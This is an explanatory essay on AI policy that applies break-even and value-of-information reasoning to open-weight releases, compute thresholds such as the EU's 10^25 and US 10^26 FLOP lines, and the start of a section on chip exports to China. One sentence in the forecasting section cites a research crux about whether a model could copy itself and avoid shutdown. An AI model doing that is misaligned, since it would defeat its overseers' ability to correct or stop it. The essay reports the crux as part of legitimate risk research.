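# The uncertainties that decide AI policy choices, from compute thresholds to open weights

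## How to tell which uncertainties decide a policy

AI policy is the set of laws, export rules and company commitments that govern how people build, sell and share powerful AI models. Much of it addresses extreme harms, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help or a loss of human control over AI systems. Experts disagree enormously about how likely these harms are, but governments and developers still have to decide where to set compute thresholds (amounts of training computation above which legal duties apply), whether to sell advanced chips to China, and whether to close the other routes by which foreign developers catch up. They also have to decide whether to publish a model's weights, whether to restrict open models from abroad, and whether to make DNA manufacturers screen their orders. Other proposals would require official approval before a model's release or delay the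 training of the next one.

People can often settle these policy choices without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 study in which eleven people worried about AI debated eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters (generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events). After eight weeks, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic at 0.12%. But one sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should draw the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. The two camps may be closer still on narrower questions. In a forum discussion, *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which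 ran the study, wrote that superforecasters and domain experts had so far been relatively aligned on AI's biological and cyber risks and on the safeguards against them.

A hinge uncertainty is an unsettled factual question whose answer would change which option is best. Whether the risk was 1% or 25% was not a hinge uncertainty for that sceptic, because the same option was best either way.

Some technical terms come up in nearly all eight decisions. Developers train an AI model by adjusting its parameters, or weights, using a vast quantity of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Regulators like this measure because developers can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do, though how well it tracks ability is a separate question. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight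 model, so its developer cannot recall copies or monitor how people use them. People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host, who can monitor use and deny access.

### The break-even point

The break-even point is the value of an uncertain quantity at which two options are equally good. US agencies have long used it for benefits they cannot price. *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a guide from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs for agencies that write federal rules, gives the example of a water-quality rule that costs $105 million a year. Nobody knows the dollar value of cleaner rivers, but the rule is worth adopting if they are worth at least that much a year. Once an agency understands what the rule would do to the rivers, it may find that easy to judge.

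The same move works on a release decision. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish the weights of a new model. Publication would bring benefits worth 4 units, and a catastrophe would cost 1,000. (The units are arbitrary and the numbers invented; only the ratio matters.) Write *r* for the chance of catastrophe if the developer withholds the weights, and *m* for the marginal risk of release, meaning the risk that the release adds beyond what would exist without it. Then:

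Value of withholding = −1,000 × *r*

Value of releasing = 4 − 1,000 × (*r* + *m*)

Releasing minus withholding = 4 − 1,000 × *m*

The difference is zero when *m* is 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. The developer should release if *m* is lower and withhold if it is higher.

The total risk *r* cancels out of the comparison. Someone who puts it at 5% expects to lose 50 units even if the developer withholds, and someone who puts it at 50% expects to lose 500, but the gap between the two options is the same for both, so their disagreement doesn't affect the choice. A much smaller disagreement, over whether release adds 0.1 or 1 percentage point of risk, reverses it: at 0.1 point release gains 4 − 1 = 3 units, and at 1 point it loses 10 − 4 = 6.

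Total risk cancels only because *m* is a fixed number of percentage points. If release instead increased the existing risk by a hundredth of its value, it would add 0.05 points at a total risk of 5%, and the developer should release. At 50% it would add 0.5 points, and the developer should withhold. Total risk would then decide the choice, with a break-even point of 40%. So anyone who calls total risk irrelevant to a decision needs to explain how the policy affects that risk. Total risk also has a smaller effect through the benefits. If a catastrophe would wipe those out too, the break-even marginal risk falls to about 0.38 points for someone who puts total risk at 5% and 0.20 points for someone who puts it at 50%, though neither shift changes the decision when *m* is 0.1 or 1.

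### What an answer is worth

Even when we know that a question decides a policy, we still have to decide how much to spend on answering it. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. *Information Systems in Management Science*, an article on the economics of information, gives the textbook definition as the value of the outcome with the information minus its value without it, but warns that applying this to real situations is extremely difficult, if not impossible. Real cases lack the numbers supplied in the invented case.

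Let the two answers about marginal risk be equally likely, and count everything relative to withholding.

| | Release adds 0.1 point | Release adds 1 point | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +3 | −6 | −1.5 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without information the developer compares −1.5 with 0 and withholds, which is worth 0.

With perfect information, the developer learns the true figure before deciding. Half the time the figure is 0.1 point and release gains 3 units, and the other half it is 1 point and the developer withholds, which gains 0. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 units on average.

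A study that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, will point to the low figure half the time. When it does, the low figure is 80% likely to be correct, and release is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so the developer releases. When the study points to the high figure, release is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 6 = −4.2, so the developer withholds. The study is therefore worth 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.6 units, less than half the value of certainty.

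If the study's accuracy falls to two-thirds, release after a reassuring result is worth exactly zero. At any lower accuracy, the developer would decide against release whatever the result. The study then has no value for this decision, although it still provides some information about the risk until it is no more accurate than a coin toss.

The weak spot in this arithmetic is the phrase "equally likely". In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability hides how much of an AI risk estimate is ignorance. He imagines a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden faces. The chance of rolling a star is 1/6 if you count only the evidence for stars, 4/6 if you count every face that could have a star, and 1/3 if you extrapolate from the visible faces. An expert's "25%" could rest on solid evidence or on almost none. Lohn wants policymakers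 to assess the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe separately from the strength of the evidence against it.

His objection weakens the value-of-information figures more than it weakens the break-even point. If the only defensible estimate of marginal risk is a range of 0.5 to 3 points, the whole range lies above the break-even point of 0.4, and the developer withholds without assigning any odds. If the range is 0.1 to 1, the developer does need odds, but can still calculate how high they must be to justify release. Release is right only for someone who gives the low figure more than a two-thirds chance. People can dispute that probability directly, which they can't do with a value of 1.5 units stated on its own.

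### When a choice cannot be undone

A developer can publish withheld weights later but cannot take back published ones. This asymmetry can change which policy is best even when everyone's estimates stay the same.

Now suppose the developer is fairly optimistic and sees an 80% chance that release adds only 0.1 point. Releasing today is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, which beats never releasing. But suppose also that the true figure will be known in a year, and that a year's delay removes a quarter of both the benefits and the harms of release. Waiting and then releasing only if the figure is low is worth 0.8 × 2.25 = 1.8, so the developer should wait. With a closed model, the developer can launch now and withdraw the service after a year if the figure is high. That is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.1, so launching at once is best. The best choice depends on whether the developer can still act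 on the figure once it is known, since the developer's beliefs are the same in all three calculations.

Waiting can also be irreversible. If a delay would let a rival take a permanent lead, that is a reason to act sooner.

Irreversible steps are also harder to get right when several parties can each take them alone. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, each runs one independent study that is 80% reliable, and the true marginal risk is the bad 1 point. A single developer would release by mistake 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five gets a falsely reassuring result is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and one release is enough to create the risk. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win it. Rational bidders lower their bids to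 allow for this, and a developer able to act alone should likewise discount its own reassuring estimate. Sharing results helps more. If the five pooled their studies and followed the majority, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 6%.

### Measuring which questions matter

In real disputes, people have to work out which quantity is pivotal. The most developed systematic attempt to do this is from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each for a probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and then for plausible earlier events that would shift that probability a lot.

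A conditional tree is a diagram of the result that starts from today's estimate and branches at each indicator event according to whether it happens. Every branch ends in a revised probability of the final outcome. *Conditional Trees* gives a medical example in which learning that someone has been vaccinated halves their chance of infection, and then learning that they were exposed to the virus multiplies it by 3.5.

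The researchers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions with exact rules for settling them, and asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how far it would move them. The score, which they also call value of information, is the expected shift in belief. An event that would change everything but almost certainly will not happen scores low. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, give the standard formula. If *p* is the current probability of the final outcome, *q* the chance that the indicator event occurs, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ the revised probabilities if it does and does not, then the score is

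H(*p*) − *q* × H(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*) × H(*p*₀)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at one bit for a probability of 50% and falls to zero at certainty.

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on public forecasting sites. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and society responding ineffectually, would remove an expected 6.3% of the raters' uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. The method seems to find better questions, but the ranking is shaky because it rests on eight people, and McCaslin and colleagues note that the top question for 2030 owed much of its rank to one enthusiastic rater. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has put ten of the project's questions to the forecasting site's public.

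Even good questions did little to narrow disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues gathered some 250 ideas for cruxes, their word for the near-term questions that would most change each side's mind. One of the best asked whether independent evaluators would find, by 2030, that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 points to about 21.5. *The Crux List*, a very long catalogue of open questions about losing control of AI, similarly finds no compact central disagreement to resolve. The disagreement is at least largely about how the world works. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments over AI risk, about 40% of the root disagreements on existential risk concerned cause and effect, compared with 29% of premises in general. Value judgements were no more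 common where people disagreed than elsewhere.

For a policymaker, these scores have a more serious limit than sample size. They measure how much a belief about total risk moves, and the release example showed that this belief can change without changing the decision. Under the entropy formula, learning whether total risk is 5% or 50%, at even odds, scores about 0.21 bits, while learning whether a release adds 0.1 or 1 point to a 5% risk scores about 0.0003 bits. The belief-based measure therefore scores the first question some 700 times higher, although its answer is worth nothing to the developer and the other answer is worth 1.5 units. In McCaslin and colleagues' plan for a forecasting project, a later stage would identify hinges by asking experts and forecasters which policies would most reduce the risk, and at what cost.

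Results from 2026 are discouraging about whether AI models can name the uncertainties that decide a policy. Dai and colleagues had eight models propose intermediate questions for 293 events traded on the prediction market Polymarket, and scored each question by how far the market price moved when its answer became known. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. Scores rose steeply with general ability, so the stronger models released since then probably do better. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict which factual questions their own forecasts would disagree on, then generated many forecasts and compared them in pairs. The predictions matched the actual points of disagreement less often than a random reshuffling would have. Most of the models were small, but people probably also need to work through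 a decision several times under different assumptions and see where the answers differ, rather than try to name the deciding uncertainties in advance.

### Three questions for any decision

Anyone weighing one of the eight decisions can start by checking whether the disputed estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point. This requires rough figures for the costs and benefits, which many public arguments don't include. Without them, nobody can tell whether a disagreement, however large, is relevant to the decision.

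The next test is whether the policy acts on the disputed quantity. A rule about open weights changes what people can do with downloaded models, so it affects the marginal risk of release but not the dangers of closed models. In *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, a talk about choosing what to work on, Cotton-Barratt proposes that a good target is something we can significantly affect and that significantly affects the outcome, and that we should also know which direction of change is better. He adds that a quantity nobody is trying to change, such as the date at which very capable AI arrives, still matters if different values of it would call for different work. To decide which date to plan for, he multiplies the likelihood of each date by the leverage of work aimed at it. If arrival in five years is half as likely as arrival in fifty, but a year of safety work achieves four times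 as much if AI arrives early, preparing for the early date is worth twice as much. In the version of the release example where publication multiplies the existing danger, total risk likewise affects the choice even though the policy doesn't act on it.

Timing also matters, because some evidence can't arrive before the decision must be made. A developer can run a trial of how much a model helps with biological work before publishing its weights, but nobody can find out whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 in time for any of these decisions. An uncertainty can still decide a policy when useful evidence won't arrive in time, but policymakers then have to choose based on current probabilities and on which mistake would be easier to reverse.

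A decision may depend on several uncertainties. If people also disagree about the benefits of release, with estimates from 0.5 to 20 units, the break-even marginal risk ranges from 0.05 to 2 points, and the choice requires estimates of both benefit and risk. Sometimes no uncertainty decides the choice. For example, a safeguard that costs 0.1 units is worth adopting if it removes at least 0.01 points of risk. If every serious estimate of the reduction is higher than that, more research on the exact figure will not change the choice.

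Whether a factual dispute decides someone's policy choice can also depend on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. Someone who counts it as a loss of 10,000 units instead of 1,000 breaks even at 0.04 points, so they would withhold the weights whether release added 0.1 point or 1.

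## Compute thresholds and whether capability tracks training compute

Any law aimed at the most dangerous AI models needs a rule for identifying them. Most existing laws use a compute threshold. Legislators have to decide whether to use one and where to set it, and their choice depends largely on how well training compute tracks what a model can do.

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses systemic risk, unless its developer can show that it is less capable than the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, list the resulting duties: the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

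American lawmakers mostly use 10²⁶, ten times as much. The figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. The Center for Data Innovation's August 2026 essay *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* finds no strong technical basis for the figure and notes that no model on the market had reached it when the order came out. California, New York and Illinois have since written the threshold into law, and reserve their strictest duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

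Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, proposed a lower federal threshold in June 2026, combined with a test of company size. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which leaked in October, also set the threshold at 10²⁵, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The draft would override the three state laws, as Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, so its threshold would replace theirs.

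| Rule | Compute line (FLOP) | Other test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Developer may show that the model is less capable than the leaders | Law |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | $500 million in revenue for the strictest duties | Law |
| Great American AI Act | 10²⁶ | As in California | House discussion draft |
| Anthropic's June framework | 10²⁵ | Over $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Proposal |

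The European Commission can change its compute threshold by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that does not reopen the AI Act, and can cite improvements in algorithms and hardware as grounds. California's law requires only a yearly reassessment of its threshold.

### Why legislators count operations

Developers begin training a language model by having it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and the model's loss is a score for how bad its predictions are. Researchers have found that loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as compute grows. In its simplest form, this scaling law is

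*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α)

where *L* is the loss, *C* is training compute, *E* is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and *A* and α are constants fitted to past training runs. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor. Lower loss usually comes with better performance on practical tasks, which is why a count of operations can tell a regulator something about ability.

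Training compute is easy to estimate. A common approximation is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token of training text, so training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer knows both numbers before training starts. This matters for duties such as protecting the weights from theft, which are of little use if they begin only once the model is finished.

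Heim and Koessler add some practical advantages of measuring compute. Cloud companies can check how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Developers can't easily get under a compute threshold without weakening the model, because with a given method less compute means a less capable model. By contrast, a developer might lower a model's benchmark score without making it much less capable. Training cost also rises with compute. At 2024 rental prices, they estimate that a 10²⁶ run costs about $70 million and a 10²⁵ run about $7 million, so a high enough threshold wouldn't affect universities and small firms.

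They make a much more modest claim for compute as a guide to danger. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each link is imperfect and the imperfections compound. If each of the three correlations were 0.8 and their errors were independent, compute and risk would correlate at only 0.8³, or about 0.51. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

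### What weakens the link

The case for compute thresholds was strongest when pretraining used nearly all training compute. Writers from Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI estimated in a joint 2025 critique that pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute when EU officials drafted the AI Act. Developers have since found other ways to use compute to improve capability, but a simple total counts every operation equally.

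The biggest change is reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to successful answers. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on graduate-level science questions and 50% on hard mathematics problems, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. The additional training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, though o1-high also takes longer to produce each answer. Epoch AI argues that using the same compute for more pretraining would barely have changed the scores. Reinforcement learning also raised the score of R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition, using about a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute.

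Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because later training used little by comparison, usually about 1% of the pretraining total and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. That reason has since weakened. By Epoch AI's figures, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, reasoning training that starts with a tenth of pretraining's compute would catch up within months. Its growth must then slow, because developers would be spending most of their budget on it, but by then a count of pretraining alone would miss about half of training compute.

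Other compute is harder to attribute to a single model. Developers use existing models to write training text, and generating this text for Microsoft's phi-4 used about a quarter as much compute as its pretraining. The EU counts this compute, but Biden's order did not. A model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and a similar data pipeline would total about 1.1 × 10²⁶ under the EU's method and stay below 10²⁶ under the order's. The discrepancy is probably minor, since at fourfold yearly growth a 25% difference is about two months of progress. Reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, are a larger gap in principle. Developers may generate millions of responses to build one, and its quality largely determines what the model being trained learns, but neither method counts the compute used to build it.

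Derived models are a more serious problem. Through distillation, a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one and count only the small model's training compute. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of its training compute. If that ratio held for a current model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the copy would need about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fall below every threshold in the table. The ratio may well be worse for the hardest tasks. The large model's developer has still crossed a threshold once, and regulators can examine what the developer learned from that model. New York's law explicitly covered distilled models until the legislature dropped the clause in March 2026 to match California.

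### Computation at the time of use

A training threshold also misses the computing used to run a model after training. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and users can run many attempts and keep the best. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion operations per token, so an answer with 50,000 tokens of working takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP. A million attempts at one hard problem would take 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the EU's threshold. At the 2024 prices above, that would cost about $7,000, or a few times more in practice because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. Repetition helps most when the user can recognise a correct answer, for example by running a program to see whether it works.

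Tools also make models more capable without adding to their training compute. OpenAI's o3 did much better on tests when it could use tools, and Claude Code, a program that gives Anthropic's models access to files and other software, makes them far better at programming.

To account for the computation spent when a model is used, legislators can require evaluators to test it with good tools and a generous computing budget. They can't solve the problem by adding expected use to the training total, because nobody knows at training time how much computation users will spend, and whether a model crossed the threshold would depend on its popularity. The cost of heavy use also gives some protection at first. An attacker who needs thousands of dollars of computing per attempt is easier to stop than one who needs a single cheap answer, especially if the model is closed and its host can see the traffic.

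### How well compute predicts scores

Published correlations between compute and capability can make the link look stronger or weaker than it is, depending on which models the researchers include. Across all models of the past decade, training compute varies by many orders of magnitude, and the largest models are much better than the smallest. Among the leading models of a single year, compute varies much less, so differences in data and training methods account for more of the variation in scores.

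The correlation between training compute and ability depends heavily on how widely compute varies in the sample. Suppose that differences in method typically shift a model's ability by as much as a tenfold change in compute would. This is a plausible size, since Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training methods can improve ability by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If compute has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude in a sample of models from many years, it will correlate with ability at about 0.89 and explain 80% of the variation. In a sample from one year with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the correlation falls to about 0.45 and compute explains 20%, even though compute has the same effect on ability in both samples.

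Another flaw in the wider sample is that it covers many years. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so part of the correlation between compute and capability is due to the better methods.

These spreads are invented. Epoch AI says that our understanding of the relationship lacks a robust empirical foundation, and the jump from GPT-4o to o1-high shows how far scores can differ between models with almost the same training compute. Given the strong correlation, a regulator can be confident that a model trained with 10²² FLOP is less capable than a contemporary trained with 10²⁶, but given the weak one, the regulator should have little confidence that a model at 8 × 10²⁵ is less dangerous than one at 1.2 × 10²⁶.

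### How quickly a fixed line ages

Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of compute yields, keeps rising. If it grows by a factor *g* each year, the time until 10²⁵ FLOP achieves what once took 10²⁶ is

*t* = log 10 ÷ log *g*

With efficiency tripling each year, the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls tenfold in 2.1 years. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, better methods alone would cut the cost from $70 million to $7 million over that period. Computing power per dollar was also doubling about every 2.1 years, which would bring the cost closer to $3.5 million.

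The assumption that efficiency triples each year probably understates recent progress, because it reflects steady gains in pretraining and leaves out the jump from reasoning training. If post-training brought a single gain worth 5 to 20 times as much compute, on top of three years of tripling, efficiency would have risen 135- to 540-fold over those three years, or about 5- to 8-fold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP achieves what took 10²⁶ |
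|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years |
| 8-fold | 1.1 years |

The last two rows are a better guide to the period since 2023 than the tripling, though a one-off jump is weak evidence about the next three years. Epoch AI makes the related point that legislators could lower a threshold on a schedule if the only change were steady improvement in pretraining methods, but they can't set a schedule for new kinds of training whose returns nobody has measured.

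A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. Grok 3, released by Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2025, was the first above 10²⁶. Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵. If compute grows fourfold a year across the whole industry, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so the EU's threshold should reach the same counts about 20 months earlier. By that rough estimate, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by some point in 2025, and over 200 will have done so during 2028.

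So legislators who want to keep the number of covered models constant have to raise the threshold, while those who want to keep covering the same level of ability have to lower it. Starting from 10²⁶ in 2027, a threshold that rose with industry compute would reach 6.4 × 10²⁷ by 2030. One that tracked a fixed level of ability, with efficiency tripling each year, would fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁴. Counting efficiency gains, a model just under the higher threshold in 2030 would have the equivalent of about 1,700 times the compute that triggered duties in 2027.

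Heim and Koessler would consider raising a compute threshold if models just above it posed little risk, or if the burden on small developers and regulators grew too large. Better defences in society might also justify raising it, while more numerous or capable attackers might justify lowering it. A model that can help someone make a pathogen may become less dangerous once vaccines and screening improve, but not simply because better models exist.

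### A filter can tolerate a weak correlation

How much this decay matters depends on what happens to a model once it crosses the threshold. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an initial filter that alerts regulators to a model. Evaluations would then determine which safeguards the model needs. They compare this with US environmental regulation, where a contaminant above a set concentration triggers a fuller risk assessment. LawAI, a group that studies AI law, likewise calls compute thresholds an excellent initial filter and recommends pairing them with capability evaluations.

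A compute threshold can be useful as a filter even if it is crude. As an invented example, suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, ten of which are dangerous, and a threshold selects 100 models, including nine of the ten. Because 91% of the selected models are harmless, the threshold would be a very poor measure of danger. If every selected model had to carry safeguards costing 50 units, developers of harmless models would waste 4,550 units. If each model only needed an evaluation costing one unit, they would waste 91, and the evaluators would have a good chance of finding the nine dangerous models.

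Misses are a much bigger problem for a filter, because a model below the line never reaches the evaluation that would correct the mistake. If better methods let five of the ten dangerous models fall below the line, those five go unexamined however good the tests are. Legislators who use compute as a filter should therefore worry less about the overall correlation and more about the number of dangerous models below the line. They should also set the line lower when the duties are light, as Heim and Koessler argue, and higher when the duties are strict.

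Current laws mostly fit this pattern. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which are light duties compared with a ban or a licence. The EU also requires developers to reduce risks, but the measures they need are supposed to depend on the risk assessment rather than the FLOP count.

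For now, compute thresholds probably still cover the first models to develop a dangerous ability. Epoch AI expects new frontier capabilities to keep emerging among the developers that spend the most on compute, and those developers are far above every threshold in the table. The thresholds will work much less well for models that reach the same ability with less compute a year or two later.

### The dispute over 10²⁵

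David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, attacked Anthropic's draft the day after it leaked, asking in a post whether 10²⁵ FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He returned to the subject on November 30, and EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his complaint that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals. The article puts the proposed threshold at about one-hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP used to train leading models.

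The 100-fold ratio is right, and if industry compute grows fourfold a year, it equals a little over three years of growth. But it measures how far a model is behind the leaders, not how dangerous the model is. With efficiency tripling yearly, a training run of 10²⁵ operations today achieves what would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁶ three years ago, well above the 10²⁶ threshold that Biden's order set at the time. Anyone who thought 10²⁶ was a sensible point to start checking models for danger in 2023 has some reason to accept 10²⁵ now.

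Sacks's argument about cost is stronger. Many startups can afford a training run that costs a few million dollars, so a 10²⁵ threshold alone no longer singles out rich companies.

Anthropic's response to critics of its draft bill did not directly address the FLOP threshold. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement from Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the June framework into legislative language, and he responded to complaints about overriding state law, the power to block models and how much risk should trigger action.

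A better reply is that the framework's rules, as summarised in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, apply only to companies that pass a size test as well as the compute test. The size test requires $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, so a startup with $20 million in revenue and a $50 million research budget would be exempt however much compute it used. As long as a bill keeps the size test, Sacks's "eventually" applies only to companies that have grown that large, which can afford to write a safety report.

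But the same exemption creates a gap that Sacks didn't mention. California's revenue test only decides how strict the duties are, so a small developer above 10²⁶ still has some. Anthropic's framework exempts small developers entirely, even if their models are as capable as the leaders'. Anthropic's proposal is therefore more lenient toward small companies despite its lower compute threshold, and if it replaced the state laws, some developers would lose duties they have today.

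### Other ways to choose the models

Company-level tests avoid most of the counting problems. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for triggering regulation by features of the developer, such as its total yearly spending on AI research or on compute. That total includes spending on reward models, synthetic data, distillation and failed experiments, so nobody has to decide which operations belong to which model. A large company also can't avoid regulation by deriving a small model from a big one. The test wrongly covers big spenders whose models are harmless, though this matters little if the duties concern the company's general safety procedures. The more serious error is that it exempts a small developer with a dangerous model, which becomes more likely each year as training costs fall.

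Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about, and the Center for Data Innovation wants a federal definition based on them. Anthropic also expects that a capability threshold may make sense as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. A test can catch a distilled model that a compute threshold would miss, and exempt a large but harmless one. But it wrongly exempts models whose abilities the testers fail to bring out, and how often this happens is hard to determine. The results also come too late for a regulator to decide whether a developer should guard the weights during training, and the regulator still needs an easy-to-apply rule for who must run the tests.

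A relative threshold covers the models near the frontier at the time, as the EU does when it lets developers argue that their models are less capable than the most advanced ones. This keeps the number of covered models manageable without constant amendments. But as the leading models improve, the rule exempts older and cheaper ones that are just as able to help an attacker as when regulators first worried about them. A relative threshold therefore makes sense if the danger comes from models being ahead of everyone's defences, but not if some abilities are dangerous regardless of when a model has them.

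California legislators tried to tie the threshold to a fixed level of capability instead. As *thoughts on sb 1047* explains, a version of SB 1047, a defunct 2024 bill, also covered models below 10²⁶ FLOP if developers could expect them to match what that much compute achieved in 2024. In principle this corrects for better training methods, but someone has to estimate each new model's equivalent 2024 compute, and two developers with similar models could reach different answers. Heim and Koessler consider such "effective compute" a better proxy for risk than the raw count but much harder to measure.

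These rules make different enough errors that combining them works better than using any one alone. A company-level test could cover the large developers. Smaller developers whose models exceed a compute threshold would have to do little more than notify the government and run a standard set of tests, and strict duties would then depend on the results. This would impose some costs on startups, which Sacks would dislike, but far lower costs than the duties written for large laboratories. It would also close the gap in Anthropic's framework.

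### Whether estimates of catastrophe matter here

Where someone should set the threshold depends partly on their overall estimate of AI risk, but more on the share of that risk they attribute to models near the threshold. Suppose that lowering it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would cover 150 more models a year at a cost of $2 million each, or $300 million a year in total. If an existential catastrophe counts as a loss of $1,000 trillion (another invented figure, and many people would put it far higher), the lower threshold breaks even when the duties on those extra models reduce the yearly chance of catastrophe by three in ten million.

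In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 20% in the worried camp and 0.12% in the sceptical camp. Spread evenly over about 75 years, these are yearly chances of roughly 2,700 and 16 in a million. The worried participant should favour the lower threshold if duties on the additional models would prevent just 0.01% of the total risk. The sceptic should favour it only if they would prevent about 2%, which is a lot to expect from reporting rules for models well behind the leading ones. For anyone who thinks the true share is between those figures, the choice of threshold depends on how likely they think catastrophe is.

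A company-size test would narrow this disagreement. Most developers that earn $500 million a year from AI probably already train models above 10²⁶ FLOP, so lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would cover few new companies. If the lower threshold added only ten models a year, the sceptic's break-even share would fall to about 0.1%. The choice between the two thresholds would then matter less than whether small developers should have any duties.

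In choosing between the two thresholds, the kind of catastrophe people fear matters more than how likely they think it is. Someone who mainly fears losing control of the most advanced systems can accept either threshold, because leading models are above both. Someone who mainly fears that a cheap model will help a terrorist make a pathogen has reason to want small developers covered, even if they think the total risk is much lower.

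## Selling AI chips to China and the speed of catch-up

A government's compute threshold applies only to developers under its jurisdiction. To slow developers in China, the United States has instead restricted the chips they can buy. Since October 2022 it has banned exports to China of AI chips that match or exceed the capability of Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. In December 2025 President Trump partly reversed the ban by announcing that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers.

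The H200 is the most powerful AI chip Washington has ever cleared for sale to China. It has over six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip Nvidia could sell there before, and nine times the limit in the export rules, according to McGuire's calculations in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Washington still bans sales of the newer, faster Blackwell chips to China.

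Whether the sale is a mistake depends on whether a shortage of computing power is holding Chinese developers back, how soon Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers could end that shortage, and whether American refusals to sell speed them up. It also depends on how much a lead of a few months is worth, which in turn depends on the disputed question of how AI will develop.

### Few chips have arrived

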